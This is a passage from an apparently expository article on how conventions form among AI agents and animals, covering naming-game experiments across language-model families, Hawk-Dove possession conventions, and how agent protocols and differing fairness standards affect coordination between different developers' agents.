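The researchers ran 108 trials for each of seven model families from four developers: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 5, Google's Gemini and Gemma 4, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5. In all seven, the most capable model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78 percent of its trials. In a simpler contest with two labels and 12 agents on each side, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 trials.

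Minegishi and colleagues explain this by how firmly each model repeats the majority of its memory. If a fraction m of an agent's memory consists of one label and the rest consists of another, their formula for the probability that the agent says the first label is

x = m + w × m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

where w is the model's assertion strength. When w is zero, the agent says each label as often as it appears in memory. A higher w makes it favour the majority label. They estimated w for the three open-weight families:

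| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

Suppose an agent has heard a rival label six times, so its own label now fills 70 percent of its memory. According to the formula, the large Qwen 3.5 model would still say its own label 94 percent of the time, and the small one only 72 percent. The large model's agents therefore keep filling other agents' memories with their label, while the small model's agents increasingly spread their rivals' labels. The researchers suspect this happens because larger models are better at picking up patterns in their prompts.

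The order of the estimated strengths matched the order of wins in all nine comparisons within these families. But the estimates came from the same trials whose results they explain, so the match shows that the theory is consistent with those trials, not that it can predict new ones. The theory also works poorly in the 7 to 9 percent of trials that the small model won. It leaves out the fact that the large model's agents also repeat a small model's label firmly once it has spread.

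Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39 percent of the trials, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36 percent and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25 percent, close to the one third expected by chance. General ability may not predict the winner across families. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B won about equally often, although they score 85 and 69 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

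Two of those three models come from Alibaba, so the test covers only two developers, and the study never paired one company's large model with another's small one. Other evidence suggests that models from different companies adapt in similar ways. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave two other models 240 histories from naming games played by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini did so 94 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random choice.

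Mixed groups can also agree on names they invent. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models learn and coin Korean words, groups combining four models produced a shared name in 31 of 32 sessions. The criterion was lenient, since only two agents had to report the same name afterwards. Influence was again uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposing 25 of the 31 names. However, these groups had no rival conventions to give up.

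### Agents that refuse to switch

All the agents in those mixed groups could adapt. A company could instead program its agents to follow one rule whatever their partners do. Researchers call such agents a committed minority and measure how large a share of the group they must make up to overturn an established convention. In experiments with people, that share was between 21 and 25 percent.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the convention. Bin Tareaf estimated this threshold for seven of the twelve open-weight models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range. The threshold was 20 percent for two models and 30 percent or more for the other five. For two further models, even 40 percent wasn't enough. Two more never formed a convention, and the last wasn't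 given this test. The estimates are coarse because each is the lowest share tested that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

The threshold also depends on which convention is already in place. In simulations of one DeepSeek model, reported in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), committed agents making up 3 percent of a group could move it from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. A company whose agents never adapt might therefore impose its convention on a much larger population, or its agents might keep failing to coordinate with everyone else's.

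The threshold also depends on how well connected the committed agents are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few agents had far more partners than the rest. The median threshold was 3 percent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they had the fewest partners. A company that runs a busy booking service could therefore have much more influence than its share of all agents suggests.

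### Groups that stay divided

Agents can sometimes do well without agreeing with the whole population. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed 16 agents in networks where each had three partners. In networks made of tight clusters, agents eventually matched their partners about 89 to 94 percent of the time, although different clusters often kept different letters. Agents that linked clusters did worse because their partners followed conflicting conventions.

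Longer memory made it harder for agents to agree. In networks without tight clusters, agents that remembered two meetings eventually matched 99.6 percent of the time, but those that remembered ten matched only 85 percent. Agents with longer memories still remember meetings with partners who have since switched.

If each company's agents mostly deal with one another, private conventions could survive in the same way. An agent that meets outsiders in 5 percent of its dealings could fail with all of them and still succeed 95 percent of the time, so its developer might not notice. Enough contact can break down the division. In Graesser and colleagues' experiment, increasing the share of possible cross-group links from 10 to 20 percent raised success between the groups from 42 to 66 percent, and further links added almost nothing.

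The network can even change which convention agents adopt. Passaro and colleagues found that large groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but usually on "he" when each had four fixed partners. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair for which the agents always reached agreement.

### From names to rules

The penalty for choosing the wrong name is small. With 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch, an agent gains on average as long as it matches more than a third of the time. Minegishi and colleagues' agents lost nothing by disagreeing. Bin Tareaf's groups with shuffled lists needed roughly 6 to 11 meetings per agent to settle. Learning this way would do a lot of damage if each failure were a collision.

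Also, no agent in these games gains more from one name than from another. But agents contesting a slot may prefer different rules, and one that does better under its own rule has a reason not to adapt.

Names are also unusually easy to copy, because the agent sees exactly what its partner chose. A rule is harder to infer from a single case, as in Lewis's telephone example. If an agent takes a slot and its partner yields, the agent may have won because it arrived first, because its request was more urgent, or because its name comes first in the alphabet.

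All this learning depends on a record of past meetings. An agent that starts every task with an empty prompt treats each meeting as the first. If the record also showed which company each partner came from, an agent might keep a separate convention for each company, and both private conventions could persist without causing collisions.

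## Possession as a convention for settling contests

A possession cue is an observable fact that marks one contestant as the owner, such as who reached the slot first. An agent can see this cue even with no record of past meetings. Under the owner-keeps convention, the owner fights for the item and the intruder yields. The intruder-takes convention reverses these roles. Biologists have studied both conventions since the 1970s because many animals seem to settle disputes over territory and mates without a serious fight.

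### The Hawk-Dove game

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) asked how natural selection would shape behaviour in such disputes. One of their models is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a prize worth V. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt. A "dove" only displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. An injured animal loses C.

Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each expects (V − C)/2. Two doves settle without a fight, and each has an even chance of the prize. In the booking example, by contrast, the slot stays empty if both agents yield. If the prize adds V = 4 and injury subtracts C = 8, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

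| | Opponent fights | Opponent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | −2 | 4 |
| **Yield** | 0 | 2 |

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, a rare mutant with another strategy can't do better. Let E(J, I) be the average payoff to an individual using J against one using I. Then I is stable if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I);
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

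The second condition covers mutants that do as well as everyone else against the majority. They still can't spread if they do worse against each other than the majority does against them.

When contestants have no cue and the loss from injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V), the stable strategy is to fight with probability V/C, which is one half here. Fighting and yielding then each have an average payoff of 1.

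### Two stable conventions

Now suppose that one animal is the owner and the other is the intruder, that both know their roles, and that each animal is in either role equally often. Suppose also that ownership affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry.

If everyone follows owner-keeps, an owner gets 4 by fighting and would get only 2 by yielding. An intruder gets 0 by yielding and would get −2 by fighting. Neither gains by breaking the rule. The same four payoffs apply if we swap "owner" and "intruder", so intruder-takes is stable too. Under either convention, each animal averages 2, because it gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half.

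Ignoring the cue is no longer stable. A mutant that follows owner-keeps averages 1 against individuals that ignore roles, the same as they average against each other. But against another such mutant it averages 2, while an individual that ignores roles averages only 1. The second condition therefore fails, and the mutants can spread.

Both conventions depend on fights being harmful enough. If an injury reduced the loser's payoff by only 2, an intruder that fought an owner would expect (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets by yielding. Everyone would then fight, whether owner or intruder.

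### When the two conventions meet

Suppose an agent that follows owner-keeps meets one that follows intruder-takes. When the first agent is the owner, both fight and each expects −2. When it is the intruder, both yield and each expects 2. Since each case occurs half the time, both agents average 0. The full set of averages for the row agent is:

| | Partner follows owner-keeps | Partner follows intruder-takes | Partner ignores the cue |
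|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner-keeps** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Intruder-takes** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Ignore the cue** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a fraction q of partners follow owner-keeps and the rest follow intruder-takes, an agent gets an average payoff of 2q by following owner-keeps and 2(1 − q) by following intruder-takes. It should follow whichever convention is more common.

When partners are evenly split between the two conventions, following either one averages 1, the same as ignoring the cue. This tie depends on the numbers chosen. If the penalty for injury were 20 instead of 8, a shared convention would still average 2, but opposite conventions would average −3. A population split evenly between the conventions would then average −0.5, while one that ignored the cue and fought one time in five would average 1.6. Relying on a convention that the partner may not share is therefore riskier when the penalty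 for injury is larger.

### Applying other-play to possession

Other-play requires a shared reward, so the analysis here uses a simplified slot contest in which both agents receive 1 if exactly one of them takes the slot, −1 if both do, and 0 if neither does. The agents use the same policy and are in each role equally often. The results below are derived from the definition of other-play, not from experiments.

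Suppose first that the roles are just interchangeable labels. The software gives one agent a red token and the other a blue one. The convention "red takes the slot" scores 1 in self-play. But other-play randomly relabels the colours for each agent separately, so the colour one agent sees carries no information about the colour the other sees.

Let m be the agent's probability of taking the slot, averaged over the two colours. Exactly one agent takes it with probability 2m(1 − m), and both take it with probability m². The other-play score is therefore

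2m(1 − m) − m² = 2m − 3m²

which is highest at m = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. An agent can achieve this by ignoring its colour and taking the slot one time in three. "Red takes the slot" has m = 1/2 and scores only 1/4.

Order of arrival is different because the first agent finds the slot unclaimed, while the second finds a claim already there. A symmetry must preserve how the game unfolds and what each agent observes, so none can turn the first arrival into the second. Other-play therefore leaves the cue intact, and "first takes" and "second takes" both score a perfect 1.

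Other-play then can't choose between them without tie-breaking, just as it couldn't choose between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game. If each training run picks one of the conventions at random, two separately trained agents share a convention half the time and score 1. When their conventions differ, they both take the slot half the time and both leave it the other half, which averages −0.5. The overall average is 0.25.

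This is less than the 1/3 that agents could get by ignoring the order of arrival. A structural cue makes perfect coordination possible, but it can leave agents from separate training runs worse off than a meaningless label would. Using the cue is better if more than two thirds of runs settle on the same convention. At exactly two thirds, two agents from separate runs share a convention with probability 5/9, and their average score is 5/9 − (1/2)(4/9), or 1/3.

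### Why the method doesn't carry over to Hawk-Dove

In a contest, each side wants the prize for itself, but Hu and colleagues prove their results only for games in which all players receive the same reward. Treutlein and colleagues note that choosing an equilibrium is harder when players prefer different ones.

One could try to adapt other-play by rewarding both agents with the sum of their Hawk-Dove payoffs. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 8, the total is −4 if both fight and 4 otherwise, so an agent that always yields secures the maximum total whatever its partner does. Always yielding would be the only best policy with coloured tokens. If the agents could instead use order of arrival, it would tie with the two conventions but, unlike them, would work with any partner.

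But a selfish partner can exploit it. Two agents that always yield get an average of 2 each. If one developer switches to an agent that always fights, that agent gets 4 every time and its partner gets nothing. Hu and colleagues' proof that no developer gains by abandoning other-play fails here, because training no longer maximises the developer's own payoff. Each of the two ownership conventions is stable against a selfish partner, but other-play gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

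### Evidence from animals

To show that animals use ownership as a convention, researchers have to rule out the simpler explanation that owners are stronger. They can do this by having the same two animals swap roles. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons, in which one male spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. When the second male joined them, he avoided any conflict. The males later swapped roles with another female, and again the first arrival kept her. Strength can't explain both results, but whichever male arrived first may have valued the female more after the effort of bonding with her.

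A second experiment, by Larry Gilbert, made two animals owners of the same place. Male swallowtail butterflies wait on hilltops for females, and a newcomer normally leaves after a brief challenge. Gilbert let two males occupy one hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness on the other days. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, they had a long and damaging fight. One would expect such a fight if each butterfly followed owner-keeps and took itself to be the owner. But according to Yee's *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, Gilbert never published the study because a virus wiped out the butterflies before he finished it.

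*Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests* (Jacques and Dill, 1980) provides fuller data, with 304 contest results from female spiders on an artificial wall. Stationary spiders won 74 of 80 contests, while wandering spiders won 84 of 224, mostly against other wanderers. Only three contests led to physical contact. A patch of wall seemed to have little value, since the spiders stayed about six minutes on average and hunger didn't affect their chances of winning. That makes a pure convention plausible, although Jacques and Dill suspected that familiarity with an area might give spiders some advantage in the wild.

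The best-known example, the speckled wood butterfly, has not held up as well. Males occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In one experiment, a researcher caught owners and released each one after another male had moved into its patch, and the new owner always won. But Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, report that in later field observations the original owner typically won its patch back. In another experiment, males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the patch. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they fight better or value the prize more.

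Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, gives another reason to distrust simple counts of victories. An animal looking for an empty territory has to approach many occupied ones and leave each time an owner appears. An observer would count each retreat as a win for the owner, even if the animal later picked the weakest owner and fought it in earnest.

### Why owners usually keep what they have

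*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes intruder-takes behaviour as almost nonexistent in nature. The basic game can't explain this, because it treats owner-keeps and intruder-takes identically. Yee proves that owner-keeps is the only stable strategy in a similar game, but the only other strategies in that game are always fighting and always yielding. If intruder-takes were added, it would be stable too.

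A population can move towards owner-keeps if the prize is worth slightly more to owners than to intruders. Suppose it is worth 5 to owners and 3 to intruders, an injury still means a loss of 8, and everyone starts by ignoring roles and fighting half the time. An owner then expects 1.75 from fighting and 1.25 from yielding, while an intruder expects 0.25 from fighting and 0.75 from yielding. Owners therefore do better by fighting more often and intruders by fighting less often, which leads the population towards owner-keeps. Any difference in the owner's favour, however small, has the same effect.

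Intruder-takes would still be stable if a population somehow adopted it, because an owner that fought back would expect a payoff of (5 − 8)/2, or −1.5. Biologists call intruder-takes the paradoxical strategy because the animal with less to gain gets the prize, and they call owner-keeps the Bourgeois strategy. Maynard Smith and Parker prove a similar result for contests in which the animal that waits longer wins. A population that ignores the difference in value can evolve towards the common-sense rule but not towards the paradoxical one.

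The paradoxical rule, intruder-takes, can become unstable when owners have an advantage in fighting. If the owner wins a fight with probability x, the rule is stable only when C/V exceeds x/(1 − x). In the example with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 8, it stops being stable once owners win more than two thirds of fights.

Intruder-takes also has a problem that appears only when the game is repeated. Jacques and Dill quote Parker's suggestion that a displaced owner could go a short distance away and return as a newcomer. The rule would then entitle it to take the territory back, and the other animal could do the same. The two could keep trading places indefinitely, with neither holding the territory long enough to benefit from it.

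Hinsch and Komdeur (2017), in *Punish the thief*, propose another way that ownership can become stable. If owners differ in how readily they defend their property, and intruders can tell which ones will attack, selection favours intruders that avoid aggressive owners. This avoidance benefits aggressive owners, so selection favours aggression too. This can happen even when defence does little to stop any particular theft.

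Jacques and Dill mention one apparent exception, the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, in which residents reportedly retreat from intruders. They cite a single report from 1976, which shows that the reverse rule may occur in nature but is little evidence of how often it does.

Owner-keeps can also break down. Grafen argues that if animals can't breed without a territory and almost none are vacant, an animal without one has little to lose by fighting. Even if it dies, it gives up only a small chance of finding an empty territory later. It then stands to gain more by winning than it would lose in defeat, so respect for owners stops being stable. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It conflicts with Yee's conclusion that owner-keeps stays stable however rarely an individual is an owner, because Yee treats the loss from a fight as fixed.

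A colonial spider seems to show both the convention and its breakdown. *Bourgeois behavior and freeloading in the colonial orb web spider Parawixia bistriata* reports that when a spider building its web bounced at an intruder, the intruder left without a fight in 93 percent of cases. But according to the University of Sussex's *Colonial Spiders*, once all the web sites are occupied, spiders without webs ignore the bouncing and wait at the edge, where they sometimes share a large catch. They don't fight for the web, so this is a milder breakdown than the one Grafen describes.

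### Choosing whom to visit

Simulated learners can develop the opposite preference from animals. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018), each agent visits another in every round, and the two play a version of Hawk-Dove. The agents learn by reinforcement and form separate habits for hosting and visiting. When agents chose whom to visit at random and the payoffs were the same in both roles, the simulations split evenly between owner-keeps and intruder-takes. Giving one role better payoffs shifted the split in proportion.

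When agents could also learn whom to visit, intruder-takes became by far the most common result. An agent that happens to yield as a host attracts more visitors, who learn to be aggressive when they visit, which teaches the host to yield even more. When such hosts begin to visit each other, they also learn to be aggressive as visitors, and the rest of the population soon follows. The result held for populations of 20 to 2,000 agents, and owner-keeps was more common only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

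Foley and colleagues assume that a host who yields doesn't lose its home permanently and that resources aren't severely limited. They conclude that ownership is common in nature because holding a territory has real value, and that avoiding fights alone doesn't explain how common it is.

### Which reasons apply to software agents

Software agents could well differ in how much they value the same resource. An agent that has held a booking for a day may have arranged other bookings around it, so it would lose more by giving it up than a newcomer would gain. If the training rewards include that loss, they favour the owner-keeps convention in every run. Two requests made a fraction of a second apart create no such difference in value, and Foley and colleagues' simulations with random visits suggest that the two conventions are then equally likely.

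Endless exchange is a problem only if the loser can come back. Suppose two agents each need a computer for an hour, and a displaced agent can submit a new request after a minute. Under intruder-takes, they would keep interrupting each other and neither would finish. Self-play should discourage this rule if the training games are long enough for the loser to return. In a game that ends after one contest, the two conventions would earn the same reward.

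Agents that can choose which services or partners to approach may behave more like Foley and colleagues' visitors, which would favour intruder-takes. The feedback that Hinsch and Komdeur describe would require intruders to know something about how willing an owner is to defend its claim, for example from a public record of its past disputes.

Grafen's argument also applies to some software agents. An agent with a slow connection may arrive second every time, and it would then never get the slot under the owner-keeps rule. It has a reason to respect the rule only if a collision would make it lose something it could otherwise keep, such as a fee or access to the service.

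Software agents that share a convention can still fight, as Gilbert's butterflies did, if they disagree about who came first, for example because their clocks differ. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a cue can settle contests without predicting who would win a fight, but contestants need accurate information about the cue. Suppose both agents follow owner-keeps in the game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 8, and each independently mistakes its role one time in ten. They fight in 9 percent of contests, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1.64.

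### Bold and cautious agents

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid without colliding. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for every step. In one set-up the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles.

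Although the set-ups were symmetric, only one agent learned to avoid the other. It stepped aside when they met head-on and waited when their paths crossed, while the other agent learned to go straight to its goal. Going straight earns the most if the other agent gives way, giving way earns somewhat less, and a collision earns the least. As in Hawk-Dove, neither agent can gain by changing its behavior alone.

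Each agent here keeps the same role whatever its situation, so this isn't yet a possession convention. The bold agent happened to find the reward first during training, and it then went straight every time. Under owner-keeps, the same agent would go first when it arrived first and give way when it arrived second.

If each training run produces one bold agent and one cautious one, two agents drawn at random from separate runs would both be bold a quarter of the time, and would probably collide. Another quarter of the time both would be cautious, and each might wait for the other. Agents that shared a possession convention could avoid both outcomes, because the order of arrival would assign them different roles at each meeting.

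Researchers could test whether the agents follow a rule of possession by varying which one reaches the crossing first and letting both see the order. If the agents were using arrival order, reversing it would also reverse which one gave way.

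## Would agents from different developers share a possession convention?

Reversing the order of arrival can show whether two agents follow a rule of possession, but it can't show whether another company's agents follow the same rule. There is a simple argument that they wouldn't:

1. Several possession rules are stable once everyone follows them.
2. Chance events in training determine which of these rules an agent learns.
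3. Each developer's agents train mainly with their own kind.
4. Nothing that happens later brings different developers' agents into line.

If all of this is true, agents from different companies would share a possession convention only by luck. With two equally likely rules, two companies would match half the time, and five companies would all match one time in sixteen.

Both owner-keeps and intruder-takes can be stable rules. Even where intruder-takes fails, agents could follow different versions of owner-keeps, because that rule doesn't specify what makes someone the owner or when ownership ends. Many answers to those questions would be stable if everyone used them.

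### Common training text

Agents that learn a symmetric contest from scratch may well settle on a convention by chance. Language models, though, start from human writing, and people presumably write far more about serving whoever came first than about serving whoever came last. Barrie and Törnberg suggested that common training text might explain how models coordinate in naming games, and it could also lead models to the same possession convention.

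The most relevant evidence comes from *Who Owns That?*, in which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 short stories about disputed property to 108 people in China and 24 language-model configurations from several developers. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants. The researchers scored agreement between two respondents as 1 minus the share of points one would have to move to match the other, averaged over the stories. Pairs of people scored 0.70 on average, and pairs of models scored 0.83. The models converged on a single judgement in 28 stories, and the people in 18.

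That counts against pure chance. But the models disagreed about a story that closely resembles a contest over who came first. Someone uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and someone else later finds and takes it. The typical human answer gave all 100 points to the later finder. One group of models gave the later finder about 70 points, and another gave about 40. Xiao and colleagues counted a group only if several model configurations supported it, so a single odd model can't explain the split. Agents from the two groups could agree that the owner keeps the amber but disagree about who owns it.

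Two agents can agree completely about who has the better claim and still fail to coordinate. The models divided the points more evenly than people did, but two agents can't divide a single slot. Suppose both would give the owner 70 points and the newcomer 30. If each acts on the larger share, the owner takes the slot and the newcomer yields. But if each takes the slot with a probability equal to its own share, exactly one of them takes it only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

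### What counts as first, and when a claim ends

Suppose every developer's agents accept "first come, first served". Two of these agents, A and B, then request the same slot over connections of different speeds.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its request | 0 ms | 20 ms |
| Request reaches the service | 90 ms | 50 ms |

A sent its request first, but B's arrived first. If A's developer defines "first" by when a request is sent and B's developer defines it by when a request arrives, both agents take the slot. If the definitions are swapped, both yield.

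This is a much smaller problem than opposite conventions, which fail every time. If the two orders differ in one contest in ten, agents with different definitions fail only in those contests. About half of the failures are collisions and half are empty slots. Agents can therefore share most of a convention and still fail in the close cases where they need it most.

Agents can also disagree about when a claim ends. Suppose A treats an unpaid booking as valid for ten minutes and B treats it as valid for five. If A made the booking, both agents consider themselves entitled to the slot between the fifth minute and the tenth. If B made it, the slot goes unused for those five minutes, because B has given it up and A still respects B's claim.

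Models may also differ from the people they work for about when a claim ends. Xiao and colleagues varied how far other people in a story recognised a later holder as the owner. When recognition was greater, models gave the later holder about 16 more points, while human participants gave about 4 fewer. An agent might therefore accept that its user's claim has passed to someone else when the user would not.

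### Whom the agents train and work with

Developers have a practical reason to make their agents work well with copies of themselves. Hayler and colleagues point out that a provider may want one model to direct several others as helpers. Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a project of this kind at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of the company's Claude model wrote a 100,000-line compiler together, and none of them worked with another company's agent.

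Agents from different companies now meet in ordinary work, particularly in shared software projects. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, cite earlier work on 33,596 pull requests (proposed edits that a project can accept or reject) by coding agents, in which 79 percent were open at the same time as another agent's. Only a small minority of the overlapping pairs came from different agent families.

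Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether mixed pairs clash more often. For a sample of pairs, they tested whether the version-control program Git could merge the two sets of edits automatically. It couldn't in 41.7 percent of mixed pairs and 19.8 percent of same-family pairs. Much of that gap may come from differences between the projects and between the agents, rather than from private conventions. In 60 projects that had both kinds of pair, the rates were 43 and 28 percent, and a difference that large could plausibly be chance (p = 0.078). The researchers also calculated that mixed pairs would conflict about 37 percent of the time if each agent family kept its usual conflict rate. They explicitly don't claim that mixing companies causes more conflicts.

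Merge conflicts are a poor measure of possession because two agents can edit the same lines without either detecting the other, in which case neither has claimed or yielded anything. Meeting another company's agents at work changes an agent's policy only if the agent keeps a record of the meetings or its developer trains on them. For now, then, agents do seem to train mainly with others from the same developer, although a developer could change this by adding rivals' models to its pool of training partners.

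### Rules built into the environment

Carlini's agents claimed a task by writing a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick a different one, so the agents didn't need to learn who should get it. Each agent deleted its file after merging its work.

The agents followed the owner-keeps convention, but this is weak evidence about what Claude has learned, because Git determined which agent was first. Another company's agent working in the same project would have got the same result from Git.

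With such a lock, Git can stop a second agent from creating the same file, but the agents themselves must avoid duplicating the work and recognise when two names refer to the same task. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests whose nearly identical titles suggest the same task, but in 80 percent of them the two agents had changed no file in common.

A simple lock also doesn't expire. Carlini mentions that one agent accidentally killed its own process. If an agent does this while holding a lock, the other agents have to decide whether its claim has ended.

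Developers can put a rule in three different places, and an agent that hasn't learned the rule behaves differently in each case.

| Where the rule is | Example | What an agent that ignores the rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| The trained policy | The agent has learned to yield to whoever came first | Take the item |
| Written instructions | The prompt lists which agent owns which files | Edit another agent's file |
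| The environment | The software refuses edits to files the agent doesn't hold | Try, and fail |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, recommends both written and enforced rules. Users can state in an instruction file that each session owns certain paths. They can also give each session its own working copy of the project, and the tool then blocks edits to the main copy.

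*Claim Plane* (2026) presents a system that enforces agents' claims. Agents declare what they intend to change and receive leases, which are claims that expire. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, so the system can reject a late edit from an agent whose lease has ended. The software determines who came first and when a claim lapses in the same way for every company's model.

Enforcement can also prevent a convention from forming. If the software refuses a late claim and the attempt has no other consequence, an agent loses nothing by claiming everything, so training gives it no reason to learn to yield. The agent would look well behaved in that environment but might take every slot in one where the software doesn't refuse late claims.

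### What the agent protocols settle

Two protocols now connect agents and services from many companies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, and Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. More than 150 organisations support A2A. By design, a client sees the state of its task but not the other agent's model, memory or plans, so it can't use A2A to inspect which convention that agent has learned.

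A2A and the Model Context Protocol both have rules about who controls a task, but the rules differ. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an A2A server assigns each task an identifier and must check the caller's authority on every operation. Ghumare adds that holding the identifier should not be enough for access. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks extension* also favours tying tasks to authorised callers, but states that many servers can't do this. On those servers the identifier is the only protection, so anyone who obtains it can use the task.

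The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) also removed sessions, which had linked a client's successive requests. A server that needs to keep data between requests now issues a handle, which the client sends back with later requests. The server must keep its own record to determine who claimed a slot first.

None of these rules determines which of two clients should get the last slot. A task identifier refers to work that a server has already accepted, and the service behind the protocol decides which request to accept. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) similarly argue in *MPAC* that MCP has no rule for two agents calling the same tool at once, and that A2A assumes one person or organisation controls all the agents. The second claim seems too strong, since Ghumare's main example involves delegating to another company's agent. Qian and colleagues are also promoting an alternative,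 but they are right that neither protocol ranks competing claims.

Their alternative, MPAC, works as follows:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to change and for how long its claim should last.
2. A central coordinator puts all the messages in one order and reports any overlap.
3. The agents state their positions, and can pass the dispute to an arbiter.
4. If nobody settles it in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to the disputed item.
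5. If an agent disappears, another can apply to take over its claim.

The agent that announces first does not automatically win a dispute. In one demonstration, an agent wanted to fix a security flaw in files that another agent wanted to tidy up. Both agreed that the security fix should go first, deciding by urgency rather than order of arrival. Both agents were Claude, so the demonstration does not show whether agents from two different companies would have chosen the same criterion. The coordinator does apply a first-come rule later, when it rejects changes based on an outdated version of a file.

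The claim that nothing later makes agents follow the same rule is therefore false wherever a single service controls the resource and enforces one rule. It remains plausible for two delivery robots at a narrow doorway, or for agents whose protocol reports a conflict but leaves them to resolve it.

### Different standards of fairness

Developers find it harder to agree on written standards when they prefer different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train agents separately and each has a reasonable idea of fairness. In its simplest game, two players each choose B or S.

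| | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S. They could also choose between B and S with a coin flip that both can see.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
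|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

A utilitarian standard maximises the total payoff and selects B. An egalitarian standard maximises the lower payoff and selects S. John Nash proposed maximising the product of the payoffs, which selects the coin. All three are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the answer. But if player 1's developer trains for the utilitarian standard and player 2's developer trains for the egalitarian one, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and both get nothing.

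Stastny and colleagues tested this in repeated games with two training methods. One, a form of tit-for-tat, starts from a chosen standard of fairness and punishes partners who cheat. The other, LOLA, doesn't specify a standard and has each agent consider how its actions will affect what the other agent learns.

In games that have one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated even with partners from other training runs. In the game above and a more complex one in which agents collect coins, agents still did well with their training partners. With separately trained partners, scores fell a little when both agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

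In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it. Chance can also produce this kind of disagreement, since the LOLA runs settled on different outcomes even though nobody had given them different standards.

### Flexible agents and how others can exploit them

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. Their version gives the agent a list of acceptable standards. The agent starts with one and checks how its partner behaves. If the partner seems to be following another standard on the list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed standards.

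If both agents accept both B and S, and each picks again at random after every mismatch, each new attempt has a 50% chance of matching. On average, they fail only once more after the first mismatch. In the experiments, cooperation improved even when only one agent was flexible, but it still broke down if the two lists had no standard in common.

But a partner can exploit this flexibility by refusing to adapt. The table shows the average payoffs once the agents have had time to adjust. These averages follow from the game's payoffs, assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to end up on B or S.

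| | Player 2 accepts only S | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|
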